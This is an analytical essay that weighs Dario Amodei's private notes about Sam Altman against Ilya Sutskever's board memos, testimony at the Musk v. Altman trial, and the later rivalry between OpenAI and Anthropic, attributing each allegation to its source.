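The notes add most to this explanation because they include Amodei's account of the meeting about the alleged plot and the sentence in which he calls Altman himself the problem. Other reporting also indicates that Amodei felt strongly about Altman and that others felt the same way. Daniela shared his complaint of psychological abuse, and a person who often talked with Anthropic's founders at the time told The Information that they were united by opposition to OpenAI, and above all to Altman. In 凤凰网's translation, this person remembers grown adults seriously insisting that Altman would bring about the end of the world, and says this was a very productive rallying cry.

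If they believed that, it is easier to see why so many people left good jobs at a leading laboratory during a pandemic. But most of them had presumably dealt with Altman less than Amodei had, and may have relied heavily on what he and Daniela told them.

If distrust of Altman was Amodei's only reason for leaving, he had no need to insist on not working with Brockman as a condition of staying. The other condition is also hard to explain, because it would have left Altman as chief executive of a company trying to build AGI, with Amodei still working there. Either Amodei thought directors who heard from him regularly could keep Altman in check, or he didn't mean the offer seriously. Distrust also doesn't easily explain why he stayed so long, since by the middle of 2019 he already believed he had caught Altman denying what was in a contract.

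### Power and credit

Hagey and Jin write that the reasons for the departure included "jockeying over more classic corporate issues such as power and credit." According to 凤凰网, seven people who had worked with Amodei told The Information that he kept trying to gain more control over the technology he and his colleagues were building. Big Technology reported that some people at OpenAI saw his concern with safety as a way to take over the company. His bid to become chief ethics officer and his anger at missing the Obama meeting also suggest that power and credit played a part.

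The notes are of little use in judging whether Amodei left because he wanted more power or credit. Few people write in their private notes that they want more power, and none of the published passages concerns credit. The notes do show that Amodei was intensely interested in his colleagues' motives, including Brockman's alleged wish for money and power, though he may have judged their motives better than his own.

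Ambition also doesn't explain some of what he did. He already had a vice president's title, the same publicity as the co-founders and more than half of OpenAI's computing power. In the short run, he gave up most of that for a startup with no product. Someone who mainly wanted to win would hardly have made his top demand a promise to stop competing if someone else got ahead.

His wish for power is hard to separate from his worries about safety. In 2025 he talked with Big Technology about what he had not controlled at OpenAI: when to release a model, personnel, deployment, and how the company presented itself. "Many of those things," he said, "are not things that you control just by training the models." An ambitious executive would want to control all of them, and so would someone who feared that careless people would release a dangerous system.

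### A company of their own design

Perhaps the founders simply wanted to try their own idea of how to build AI. This is Daniela's explanation, and it was Dario's until about 2024. Jared Kaplan had suggested a separate company in 2019, so the idea was at least a year old when the group formed. The founders also knew one another well. Daniela told her Stanford audience that she and Dario had between them managed the other five at OpenAI (McDowell's transcript), and that she had known Kaplan and fellow founder Chris Olah for about 15 years.

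Anthropic's founders were also tired of arguing. Jack Clark told Big Technology that they had spent half their time trying to convince other people of their views and the other half working. If that is roughly right, they could double their research time by leaving. Amodei argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that other companies are more likely to copy a successful rival than to listen to an employee arguing with his boss.

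The published parts of the notes add nothing to this explanation, because they cover what was wrong with OpenAI, not what Amodei wanted to build. The explanation also leaves out his anger. People who leave only to build something new don't usually accuse their former boss of psychological abuse. If Amodei wanted his own company whatever happened at OpenAI, he had no reason to tell Altman on what terms he would stay, unless he was only being polite.

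### Was distrust separate from the safety dispute?

Amodei's concerns about safety and trust were probably more closely connected than his 2026 statement suggests. The statement makes them sound like two separate reasons for leaving, with trust the decisive one. People who disagree about safety can compromise, but they usually do so by making promises about the future, such as to test a model before releasing it or to help a careful rival who gets ahead. These promises are only worth something if the person making them is likely to keep them.

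Suppose that in late 2020 Altman had promised Amodei strict testing before every release. Suppose also that staying at OpenAI would do ten units of good if Altman kept the promise and none if he broke it, while leaving for a small startup would do four. Amodei should then stay only if he thinks Altman is more than 40 percent likely to keep his word. He needs a promise because of the safety dispute, but whether any promise could be good enough depends on how much he trusts Altman, so he could have had the same dispute with a chief executive he trusted and stayed.

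Something similar had already happened with the Microsoft contract. Altman agreed to protect the merge-and-assist clause, and Amodei then found a term that weakened it. Whether Altman had lied or been careless, Amodei had good reason to doubt his next promise. By the time Altman came to his house, Amodei was asking for a different boss instead of a different policy, as one would expect if he no longer trusted Altman to keep agreements.

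Amodei's disagreement with Altman about safety could also have led him to conclude that Altman was dishonest. One former colleague complained that Amodei had a habit of treating his own preferences as moral ones. That habit probably made his judgment of Altman harsher, but it doesn't account for the merger provision, which really was in the contract.

Amodei's distrust of Altman therefore seems to have mattered mainly because it kept them from settling the safety dispute. His quarrel with Brockman depended less on that distrust. It began with the 2017 layoffs and continued over who could work on language models, and even a more trustworthy Altman would have had to choose between the two men.

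### What the founders have said about Anthropic's governance

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its legal form. Daniela told the Future of Life Institute in 2022 that this gives Anthropic more legal protection than an ordinary company would have if it delayed selling a language model it thought was unsafe and shareholders complained about the lost profit. She said that public benefit would legally win if it conflicted with profit, though she added that she isn't a lawyer. This seems too strong, because the law requires such a company to balance the two, as described in the introduction to her Stanford interview, and directors can favor profit when they do so.

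Dario thought the legal form mattered less than what people could learn from it. In the same interview he said that it makes a company's intentions clear, so that investors, employees and outsiders know what to expect and "no one is surprised by what you're doing". He didn't connect this to OpenAI himself, but it closely fits his experience there, where he had joined a nonprofit and later discovered a pact and a contract term that surprised him. Repeating the argument of his memo, he said the form suited AI because the field is unusually full of "market externalities", costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction.

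Amodei told Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that he had learned from "being at other companies and watching other companies" that a company whose business conflicts with its values must either betray those values or become irrelevant. He gave this as a reason for selling mainly to businesses instead of competing for consumers' attention. He had also worked at Baidu and Google, so the lesson may not have come only from OpenAI.

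Amodei's complaint in the notes was that Altman couldn't be trusted. A public benefit corporation would not have solved that problem, because a company's legal form does little to make its chief executive honest. OpenAI's nonprofit already had a duty to humanity, which on paper is stronger than any duty a public benefit corporation has.

Oversight of the chief executive is more relevant to that problem. Anthropic has a board and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the directors. Amodei mentioned both on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, when he said that an organization has to deal with "the imperfection of our leaders, including me", and of the people who oversee them. Neither he nor Daniela has publicly described the trust as a response to Altman.

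## Sutskever's memos to the board and how far they support the notes

Nearly three years after Amodei left OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist and a board member, put his own case against Altman in writing. Unlike Amodei, Sutskever has answered questions about his accusations under oath, in his 2025 deposition and at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. If he reached Amodei's conclusion from different evidence, the notes become much more believable.

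### What Sutskever sent the directors

Sutskever began by talking to other directors. One of them, Helen Toner, testified that a starting point for the firing was Sutskever confiding his concerns, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). After some discussion, the independent directors (Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. The directors asked for the memo only because Sutskever had already told them what he thought of Altman.

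On the first page of his 52-page memo on Altman, Sutskever accused him of persistently "lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another." He testified that he thought the appropriate action was "termination". He sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

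Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said "planning" was the wrong word, since removing him wasn't feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession. By this account, he had already made up his mind when the directors asked him for screenshots, and he chose ones that supported his conclusion. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) instead gives the impression of a long investigation.

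Sutskever also sent the board a separate memo criticizing Brockman, which probably explains why two page counts are in circulation. *The New Yorker* put the memos at roughly 70 pages, and according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, that figure covers the material on both men. The 52 pages in the court record concern Altman alone. The Brockman memo would then be about 18 pages, though nobody seems to have published its length.

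### How the memos compare with the notes

| | Amodei's notes | The Sutskever memos |
|---|---|---|
| Date | From his years at OpenAI, 2016 to 2020 | Autumn 2023 |
| Author's position | Research director, later vice president of research | Chief scientist and director |
| Readers | None known at the time | Three independent directors |
| Purpose | Unknown; perhaps a record for his own use | To support removing Altman |
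| Material | Mostly his own account of conversations, as far as published | Screenshots and explanatory text |
| Main charges against Altman | Deception, and a false or unsupported accusation against the Amodeis | Lying, undermining executives and setting them against one another |
| Brockman | Wanted "money and power" | The subject of a separate critical memo |

Both men accused Altman of deceiving colleagues and turning them against each other. Accusations of lying are common in office feuds, but both men also alleged something more specific, that Altman had incorrectly told someone what a third person had said or thought. In Amodei's notes, Altman says that a senior executive told him about a plot, and the executive denies it. Sutskever's memo has a section titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Mira Murati was then OpenAI's chief technology officer, Jason Kwon was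 a senior OpenAI lawyer, and the DSB was a board that reviewed the safety of models before release. The two episodes were about three years apart and involved different people.

Farrow and Marantz wrote that Amodei and Sutskever were "never close friends", in a passage that thezvi reproduced. By 2020 the two men were closer to opponents. Amodei had wanted Sutskever kept from power, and Sutskever later testified that he thought Amodei's demands unfair. They are therefore unlikely to have worked out a story together or accused Altman out of loyalty to each other, though they could have heard the same office gossip.

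### How much came from Murati

Sutskever testified that "most or all" of his screenshots came from Murati. They included texts between Altman and Brockman, and her written review of Altman. He also took several claims from her without checking them.

Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior, such as creating chaos and pitting people against each other. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he did not ask Lightcap about it. Murati also told him that Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't checked that with Brockman, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him.

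The section about Kwon most resembles the notes, but it has the same weakness. All the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever never spoke to Kwon about the matter, which concerned a model called GPT-4 Turbo, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety review. He had thought he knew whether Altman supported the review, but later realized he had only heard about it secondhand. He learned from this "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." But when the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

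In the memo, Sutskever suggested several people the directors could ask, including the OpenAI executives Bob McGrew and Peter Welinder. He did not know whether anyone had talked to McGrew, and as far as he knew, nobody on the board had talked to Welinder. Sutskever did not interview Diane Yoon, although he had written that she was present at meetings between Murati and Altman.

The memo's section on pitting people against each other includes an entry called "Daniela versus Mira", which refers to Daniela Amodei and Mira Murati. Sutskever said he had heard about this from Murati as well. The entry must refer to events before Daniela left OpenAI around the end of 2020, so it covers the same period as the notes. Sutskever's published testimony doesn't include the details. The quarrel could have been about the alleged plot, or it could have been ordinary friction between the safety staff and the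 people selling products. If it was about the plot, Murati could help confirm or correct what Dario Amodei wrote. Without the details, the entry shows only that by 2023 Murati believed Altman had set her and Daniela against each other.

A screenshot of a message from Altman is good evidence of what he wrote, whoever supplied it, although Murati could have left out messages that put him in a better light. Her account of what Lightcap said about Y Combinator is weaker evidence, because it depends on her memory and his.

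Murati has since testified by video at the trial. She said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Amodei thought Altman had done something similar to him in 2018. Murati's testimony is stronger evidence than Sutskever's repetition of what she told him, because she worked directly with Altman. She has a competing interest, since she left OpenAI in 2024 to build a rival startup, but she supplied the screenshots before she left.

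### What Sutskever saw for himself

At least one accusation in the memo came from Sutskever's own experience. He testified that Altman told him and a colleague named Jakub, evidently Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, "conflicting things about the way the company would be run." The episode resembles Altman's conflicting promises of 2018. Sutskever also wrote that Altman had undermined him and pitted Jakub against him, so he, like Amodei, was complaining partly about his own standing.

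Sutskever doubted Altman before Murati joined the company. He and Brockman had already sent an email questioning Altman's motives in September 2017. But Murati may have strengthened his distrust considerably. Sutskever testified, according to Reuters, that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time," so they did not form their 2023 opinions of Altman independently.

At the trial, Sutskever stood by the substance of the memo. He confirmed that Altman's conduct had included "undermining and pitting executives against one another", and said it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. His OpenAI stake was then worth about $7 billion, so he stood to lose a lot if his testimony damaged the company. He had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. These interests make his criticism of Altman more credible. They could also have made him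 more willing to admit faults in the memo. But those admissions are specific, and Lightcap, Kwon and Brockman could have contradicted him if they were false.

The directors had some grounds of their own. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. McCauley testified that directors were hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied dishonest behavior, Piedmont Exedra reported. Toner's complaint is that Altman kept the board uninformed, which isn't quite what Amodei accused him of. McCauley's testimony is closer to Amodei's accusation, but she was reporting what others had told the board.

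The Sutskever memos are therefore only partly independent evidence, but they are more useful for judging the notes because they depend mostly on Murati rather than Amodei. Amodei does not appear to have supplied any of the material, and the one entry known to concern his own demands is unflattering to him. Murati's and Sutskever's accounts overlap too much to be fully separate, but together they add a lot of support to Amodei's general claim that Altman misled the people around him. They add much less support to any particular scene in the notes. For instance, nothing published from the memos concerns the Microsoft contract, and even if Altman misled Murati in 2023, he may have told Amodei the truth on a given day in 2019.

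### The firing and the review

The board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, by a vote of 4–0, relying partly on Sutskever's memo, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman day 9* (2026). Toner said the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" because there was no single cause. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but hundreds of them said they would leave for Microsoft. Five days after the firing, the board reinstated Altman with Sutskever's support. Sutskever testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called the reversal "a Hail Mary". The reversal doesn't show that he had stopped believing his memo, because he could have thought Altman dishonest and still preferred him to the company's collapse. He did say that the process had been rushed, and blamed this on the board's inexperience.

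Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, then oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed Sutskever. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found Altman's conduct did not require his removal, but it published no report. Directors received the findings in oral briefings. Altman told *The New Yorker* that he believed every director who joined after his return had been briefed, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the magazine that doubts about the review might make another investigation necessary.

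The lawyers were able to question people Sutskever hadn't, starting with Kwon and Lightcap, and to find out which of his secondhand claims were true. They may have done so, but without a written report, outsiders can't use the review to support or dismiss his accusations.

### The call with the Amodeis

The weekend after the firing, OpenAI's directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Citing a person with direct knowledge, The Information reported that November that the board had approached Dario as part of an effort to make him chief executive. He quickly turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic. The Information also reported that the board approached at least three other people about the job, Nat Friedman, Alex Wang and Emmett Shear.

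In his deposition, Sutskever said he didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited about the proposal but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended almost immediately. He said he was "very unhappy" about the proposal. The other directors were "a lot more supportive", he said, and Toner seemed the most supportive.

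Toner rejected this after the deposition came out. "I wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen," she wrote in a post that Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* quotes. She also disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. Sutskever had not firmly claimed that she arranged the call, so their accounts conflict over how much the directors liked the idea. Toner's later testimony narrows that conflict a little. According to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, she said of Amodei's possible appointment, "I thought it was an option worth considering among our set of difficult options." Sutskever, who hated the proposal, may have mistaken a willingness to discuss it for enthusiasm. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos* reports that the directors were under pressure because OpenAI's executives were threatening to resign and Murati,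 whom the board had made interim chief executive, no longer wanted the post.

Sutskever didn't know what the practical obstacles were. One may have been the provision Amodei objected to in 2019, which gave Microsoft approval rights over OpenAI, including over mergers. If those rights still applied in the same form, Microsoft could have blocked a merger between OpenAI and Amodei's company.

The call also raises the question of whether the firing itself served Anthropic. OpenAI's lawyer seemed to be suggesting this when she asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, its link to Holden Karnofsky, Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela, and an article by Toner that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Whatever Toner thought of Anthropic, Sutskever wasn't trying to hand OpenAI to it when he pressed the case against Altman. He did not want the merger, and he had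 thought Toner's article close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported asking her to leave the board.

### Had the directors seen Amodei's notes?

No source shows that any director had seen Amodei's notes in 2023. Semafor comes closest. It mentions memos by Sutskever and Amodei together, then reports that some directors took "the documents" as proof that Altman couldn't be trusted. But the Semafor piece is a short summary of a very long article and probably conflates the two collections. Sutskever described sending only his own memos on Altman and Brockman.

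Sutskever's testimony also suggests that he hadn't read the notes, or at least not closely. He said he didn't know precisely what conditions Amodei had set. He was also preparing a case against Altman, and would presumably have used a detailed private record by a former head of research if he'd had one.

Some directors could easily have known Amodei's opinion of Altman without reading anything. D'Angelo and McCauley were already on the board in 2020, when Amodei and others reportedly took their doubts about Altman to it. Willison quotes a *New York Times* report from the week of the firing that compared Sutskever's frustration with that earlier episode. If D'Angelo and McCauley remembered Amodei's doubts, they may have found Sutskever's charges easier to believe. Amodei would then have had some influence on the firing, even if the board was not influenced by his notes.

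## Altman's answers, the Musk trial and the rivalry with Anthropic

Altman has usually answered Amodei's accusations one at a time, saying that he remembers an incident differently or not at all. He has also answered the charge of dishonesty more generally, by saying that he likes to please people and avoids conflict.

### Pleasing people and avoiding conflict

Farrow told The Verge that Altman never claimed the criticism was baseless. Altman thought the trait had caused him problems mostly earlier in his career, and that he had at least partly moved past it. He also thought it had helped OpenAI grow by letting him unite groups that wanted different things.

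Altman separately defended his changes of position. He told the magazine, in a passage that The Decoder quotes, that some people want a leader who is "absolutely sure of what they think", but that AI changes too quickly for that. This is a fair defense of some reversals. For example, he warned in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, then gave everyone far more capable models for free a few years later. The defense doesn't cover the Microsoft contract, because the text didn't change between his denial and Amodei's reading it aloud.

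On April 10, 2026, four days after the article appeared, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Altman published a blog post that afternoon, which TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes at length. He called the article "incendiary" and said he had underestimated the power of words. He said his aversion to conflict had caused "great pain" to him and the company, and that he was not proud of it or of how he had handled the dispute with the board that fired him. He apologized to people he had hurt.

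In the quoted passages, Altman neither admits nor denies deceiving anyone. He wrote of "personal disagreements between well-meaning people I cared about" and said he had often had to arbitrate such conflicts. That would fit Amodei's long quarrel with Brockman, though Altman named neither of them. But the complaints in Amodei's notes are largely about Altman himself.

Conflict aversion explains some of the incidents much better than others. A man who hates disappointing people might well have promised Amodei in 2018 that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, while letting those two believe they could remove him. He might also have denied that the merger provision existed just to get through an unpleasant conversation. But conflict aversion doesn't explain the accusation of plotting, because calling two senior colleagues into a room and charging them with political behavior starts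 a conflict. Altman confirms that he made that charge, and only his reported retraction of it looks like avoidance.

Altman's motive also matters less to someone who has to rely on him than to someone deciding how much to blame him. If he promised something because he wanted an awkward meeting to end, and then broke the promise, the person who depended on it was no better off than if he had planned to break it.

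A former director told *The New Yorker* that Altman combined a strong desire to please people with "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving them. Altman would accept the part about pleasing people. The director thought the two traits almost never occur together, but thezvi disagreed. He argued that plenty of people keep everyone happy in the moment without worrying much about whether what they say is true, and that Altman takes this common habit to an extreme.

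There is some evidence that Altman has not outgrown the habit. People on a tense call after his 2023 firing said he told the directors, "I can't change my personality." He doesn't recall saying it. A prominent investor told Farrow that since Altman's return it seemed clear nobody had disciplined him enough. In a passage that Daring Fireball reproduces, a senior Microsoft executive said Altman had "misrepresented, distorted, renegotiated, reneged on agreements". Microsoft was then at odds with OpenAI over a deal with Amazon, so the executive also had an interest, though one unrelated to Amodei.

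Farrow and Marantz also asked Altman whether running an AI company requires unusual integrity. They wrote that until recently he had always given a plain yes. This time he said that a lot of businesses could have a huge impact on society, and he later sent a statement that the job did demand "a heightened level of integrity". He may just have reconsidered an offhand reply, but the change also fits the complaint that his answers depend on the occasion.

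### The remark about "vibes"

Altman told the reporters that his "vibes" don't suit traditional AI safety but insisted that he still gave safety priority. When they pressed him for specifics, he said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects."

The reporters asked to interview OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, which means preventing AI from wiping out humanity. An OpenAI representative asked what they meant and said, "That's not, like, a thing." An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon objected to the impression this left. He wrote that his team, which works on alignment, was one of the company's largest research programs and had among the most computing power. Thezvi accepted that OpenAI does a good deal of alignment work, but he thought most of it concerned present systems and would not be enough for much more powerful ones.

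The "vibes" remark is only weak evidence for Amodei's claim that he and Altman disagreed about safety, because Altman made it years after Amodei left. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He is entitled to change his mind, and telling a reporter about it is, if anything, candid.

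A broken commitment from 2023 is more relevant to Altman's honesty. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told *The New Yorker* that it got between 1 and 2 percent. When the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, complained to Murati, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers also believed that OpenAI reserved its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

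This resembles Amodei's allegation that Altman agreed to a safety demand in the Microsoft deal and the company then did something else. The witnesses are different and the events came four years later, so it is useful support for his claim. But the published account doesn't show whether Altman knew the pledge was unrealistic when OpenAI made it.

### Paul Graham and the article's other readers

Paul Graham, the Y Combinator founder who disputed the quotation about lying, also objected to the article's account of how Altman left the incubator. Farrow and Marantz had written that Graham privately said Altman was removed because the partners mistrusted him. Graham replied that nobody removed Altman. By Graham's account, his wife and co-founder, Jessica Livingston, told Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI once Altman was going to run OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, and they would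 have been happy for him to stay. Graham added that he was insisting on this because he was annoyed at reading what he considered false accounts of his own actions, not to defend Altman.

Thezvi thought Graham had misdescribed the article and failed to contradict it. The two accounts conflict on whether mistrust was the reason, but they can be partly reconciled, because Livingston could have asked Altman to choose while some partners were also complaining about him.

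Late in April, Graham came closer to vouching for Altman's honesty. He posted that Altman was much like other powerful people in Silicon Valley and added, "I don't think he's less honest than Elon," as quoted in The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026). This is faint praise, since Graham was not presenting Musk, who was suing Altman at the time, as a model of honesty.

Graham also has money at stake. Gruber (2026) reported, from someone who knows several OpenAI investors, that Y Combinator owns about 0.6 percent of OpenAI. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that would be worth a little over $5 billion. Gruber concluded that Graham's own interest was worth billions, but that would require him to own about two fifths of Y Combinator's holding, and Gruber doesn't give his share. Even a much smaller share would be worth disclosing. Graham's interest also makes his restraint more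 telling, because it gave him a strong reason to say outright that Altman was honest.

Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, noted that the article contained "tons of anonymous attestations" to Altman's duplicity. Anonymity makes these accounts harder to combine, because a reader can't tell whether several of the sources worked together or whether some now work for a competitor. Farrow considered the article "very fair and even generous" to Altman.

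Thezvi thinks Altman lies a lot, but found his account of the break with Musk more accurate than Musk's.

### Altman under oath

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in federal court in Oakland on April 27, 2026, three weeks after the article came out. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning the nonprofit's work into a business. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said in early May that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

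Altman testified on May 12. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. Altman said, "I believe so," and changed his answer to yes when Molo pressed him. Molo asked if he always told the truth, and Altman eventually answered, "I'm sure there is some time in my life when I have not."

Molo then asked whether Altman had misled people he did business with. Altman replied that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo said that was not his question, and Altman answered, "I do not think so." This follows The Ringer's nearly verbatim account. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reports the line about being honest as Altman's answer to the question about always telling the truth, which makes him sound more evasive on that question than he apparently was.

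Molo also went through a list of people who had called Altman a liar or a schemer. Lopatto reported that the list included Dario and Daniela Amodei, and she thought Altman seemed confused. When Molo asked whether people had repeatedly called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said, "I have heard people say that," according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026).

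Molo then brought up the *New Yorker* article, which he told Altman "basically calls you dishonest". By then he had spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman a liar. OpenAI's lawyers objected, and Gonzalez Rogers told Molo to move on. She did not rule on whether the article was accurate, but she reminded the jurors that "lawyers' questions are not evidence", so they were not supposed to count Molo's mention of the Amodeis against Altman. Tech Brew reported that OpenAI's lawyers later complained in a brief about "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

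Some of the testimony the jury heard resembles the notes more closely than anything on Molo's list does. Helen Toner, the former director, testified that Altman habitually steered colleagues by "putting words in other people's mouths". Dario Amodei accuses him of almost exactly this in the scene with Daniela and the senior executive, who denied saying what Altman had attributed to her. Toner joined the board after the Amodeis had left, so she was presumably thinking of other occasions.

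Altman gave a small example of telling someone what he wanted to hear. Musk had texted him that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 was a "bait and switch", and Altman had replied, "I agree this feels bad." He testified that he was only trying to calm Musk down. If so, he may not have meant it. Many people do this, and it harmed nobody, but Amodei would have had trouble knowing whether Altman agreed with him or was just calming him down.

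Altman also admitted that he had an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, though in 2023 he had told the Senate that he had no equity in the company. The critic Gary Marcus, whom Gruber quotes, wrote that December that this was only half the truth and guessed that the stake was worth tens of millions of dollars. Altman could say he had meant shares in his own name. The 2018 pact raises the same problem because Altman's promise to Amodei could have been literally true while leaving out something Amodei would have wanted to know.

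### Were the notes in evidence?

The jury probably never saw the notes. Lopatto, The Ringer and Daily Journal described the cross-examination in some detail, and none mentioned Molo showing Altman a page of the notes. The early exhibits that The Verge described were mostly emails between Musk, his associates and OpenAI's founders. The lawsuit put thousands of messages and other documents on the public record, so it is hard to rule out that the notes are among them. Molo could name the Amodeis without the notes, because the article had already published their accusations.

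Brockman's private diary did become public in the case. He was a defendant, and American courts generally allow a party's own words to be used against him. Amodei was not a party and does not appear to have testified, so he has never had to defend his notes under oath, as Sutskever had to defend his memos. If Molo had offered the notes to prove that Altman lied in 2019, OpenAI's lawyers could have objected that they were hearsay, because Amodei wrote them outside court and the lawyers had no chance to question him.

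### What the verdict decided

On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was advisory, so the decision was the judge's. Gonzalez Rogers agreed with the jurors and dismissed the claims on the spot. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that Musk complained that the court had decided the case on "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

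The verdict did not settle whether Altman was honest. The jurors found that Musk had known about the conduct at issue for more than three years when he sued in 2024. They could have reached that conclusion whether they believed everything Altman said or thought him a habitual liar. Early in the trial, the judge had told them that if they thought a witness had lied about one thing, they could disregard all of that witness's testimony or only that part. They did not have to say whether they had disregarded any of Altman's testimony.

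We would not have learned much about the notes from a verdict on the merits either. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped the lawyers from offering evidence about AI safety, and when jurors asked about it, she would not let the lawyers respond. The trial was about what Altman and Brockman owed to a donor, while Amodei's complaint was about promises to a colleague, and the promise he cared about most concerned safety.

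William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said afterwards that Musk's lawsuit was an attempt "to sabotage a competitor". Musk had founded the AI company xAI about a year and a half before suing. Altman's defenders can make a similar argument about Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic.

### The rivalry in 2026

In February 2026 a photographer photographed Altman and Amodei side by side in New Delhi, and Fortune (2026) captioned the picture "not holding hands". Soon afterwards OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon while Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with it. Amodei wrote a long message to his staff about the deal, in which he referred to "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". After the message leaked, he apologized publicly for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

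The message is good evidence that the distrust in the notes had lasted. The word "often" also suggests that Amodei was judging Altman's conduct in 2026 by what he remembered from OpenAI. But he wrote it in anger about a deal that benefited his main competitor, so it adds nothing to the evidence about 2018 or 2019. He also disowned it within days, so he may have written private notes at OpenAI that he would have disowned too.

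The hostility was mutual. In April OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told her staff in a memo that Anthropic was inflating its annualized revenue by $8 billion and that Anthropic's story was built on "fear, restriction" and the belief that a small elite should control AI. Platformer, whose columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, explained that the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently and that accounting rules allow both methods. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, asked OpenAI's leaders to "stop caricaturing Anthropic."

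Amodei then alleged "dishonesty" in an interview with Bloomberg in June. By December 2026 the feud had also become a subject of long profiles, often unflattering to Amodei, in which former colleagues said he kept seeking more control and treated his preferences as moral ones.

### Does the rivalry discredit the notes?

Amodei gains if people distrust Altman, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers, researchers and investors and presents itself as the more responsible company. The month the article appeared, Platformer put Anthropic's latest reported annualized revenue at $30 billion and OpenAI's at $25 billion. Both companies were considering selling shares to the public, and investors choosing between them might care a good deal about whether Altman tells the truth.

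But the disputes began before Anthropic existed. Amodei wrote the notes while he worked for OpenAI, when making Altman look bad would have hurt the organization he was helping to build. The case also doesn't depend on him alone, since Brockman confirms the 2018 pact and OpenAI's own memo confirms that Microsoft had a say over mergers.

This reply is sound but incomplete, because it treats the rivalry as if it began in 2021. According to Sutskever, Amodei had wanted control of all of OpenAI's research. Amodei had also argued that nobody was better suited to be its chief ethics officer, and by 2020 he was asking to report to the board instead of to Altman. He was already competing for authority inside OpenAI when he wrote at least some of the notes, and that kind of competition can bias a writer as much as the commercial kind. The unflattering profiles are relevant because they describe how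 he behaved before he had a company to promote.

The age of the notes also doesn't rule out bias in how they were later shared and reported. Somebody gave the documents to Farrow and Marantz, whose 18 months of work fell almost entirely in 2025 and early 2026, when the two companies were close competitors. That person may have had a commercial motive even if Amodei had none when he wrote the notes, and could have left out pages favorable to Altman. The reporters might also have found such pages less interesting than the quarrels.

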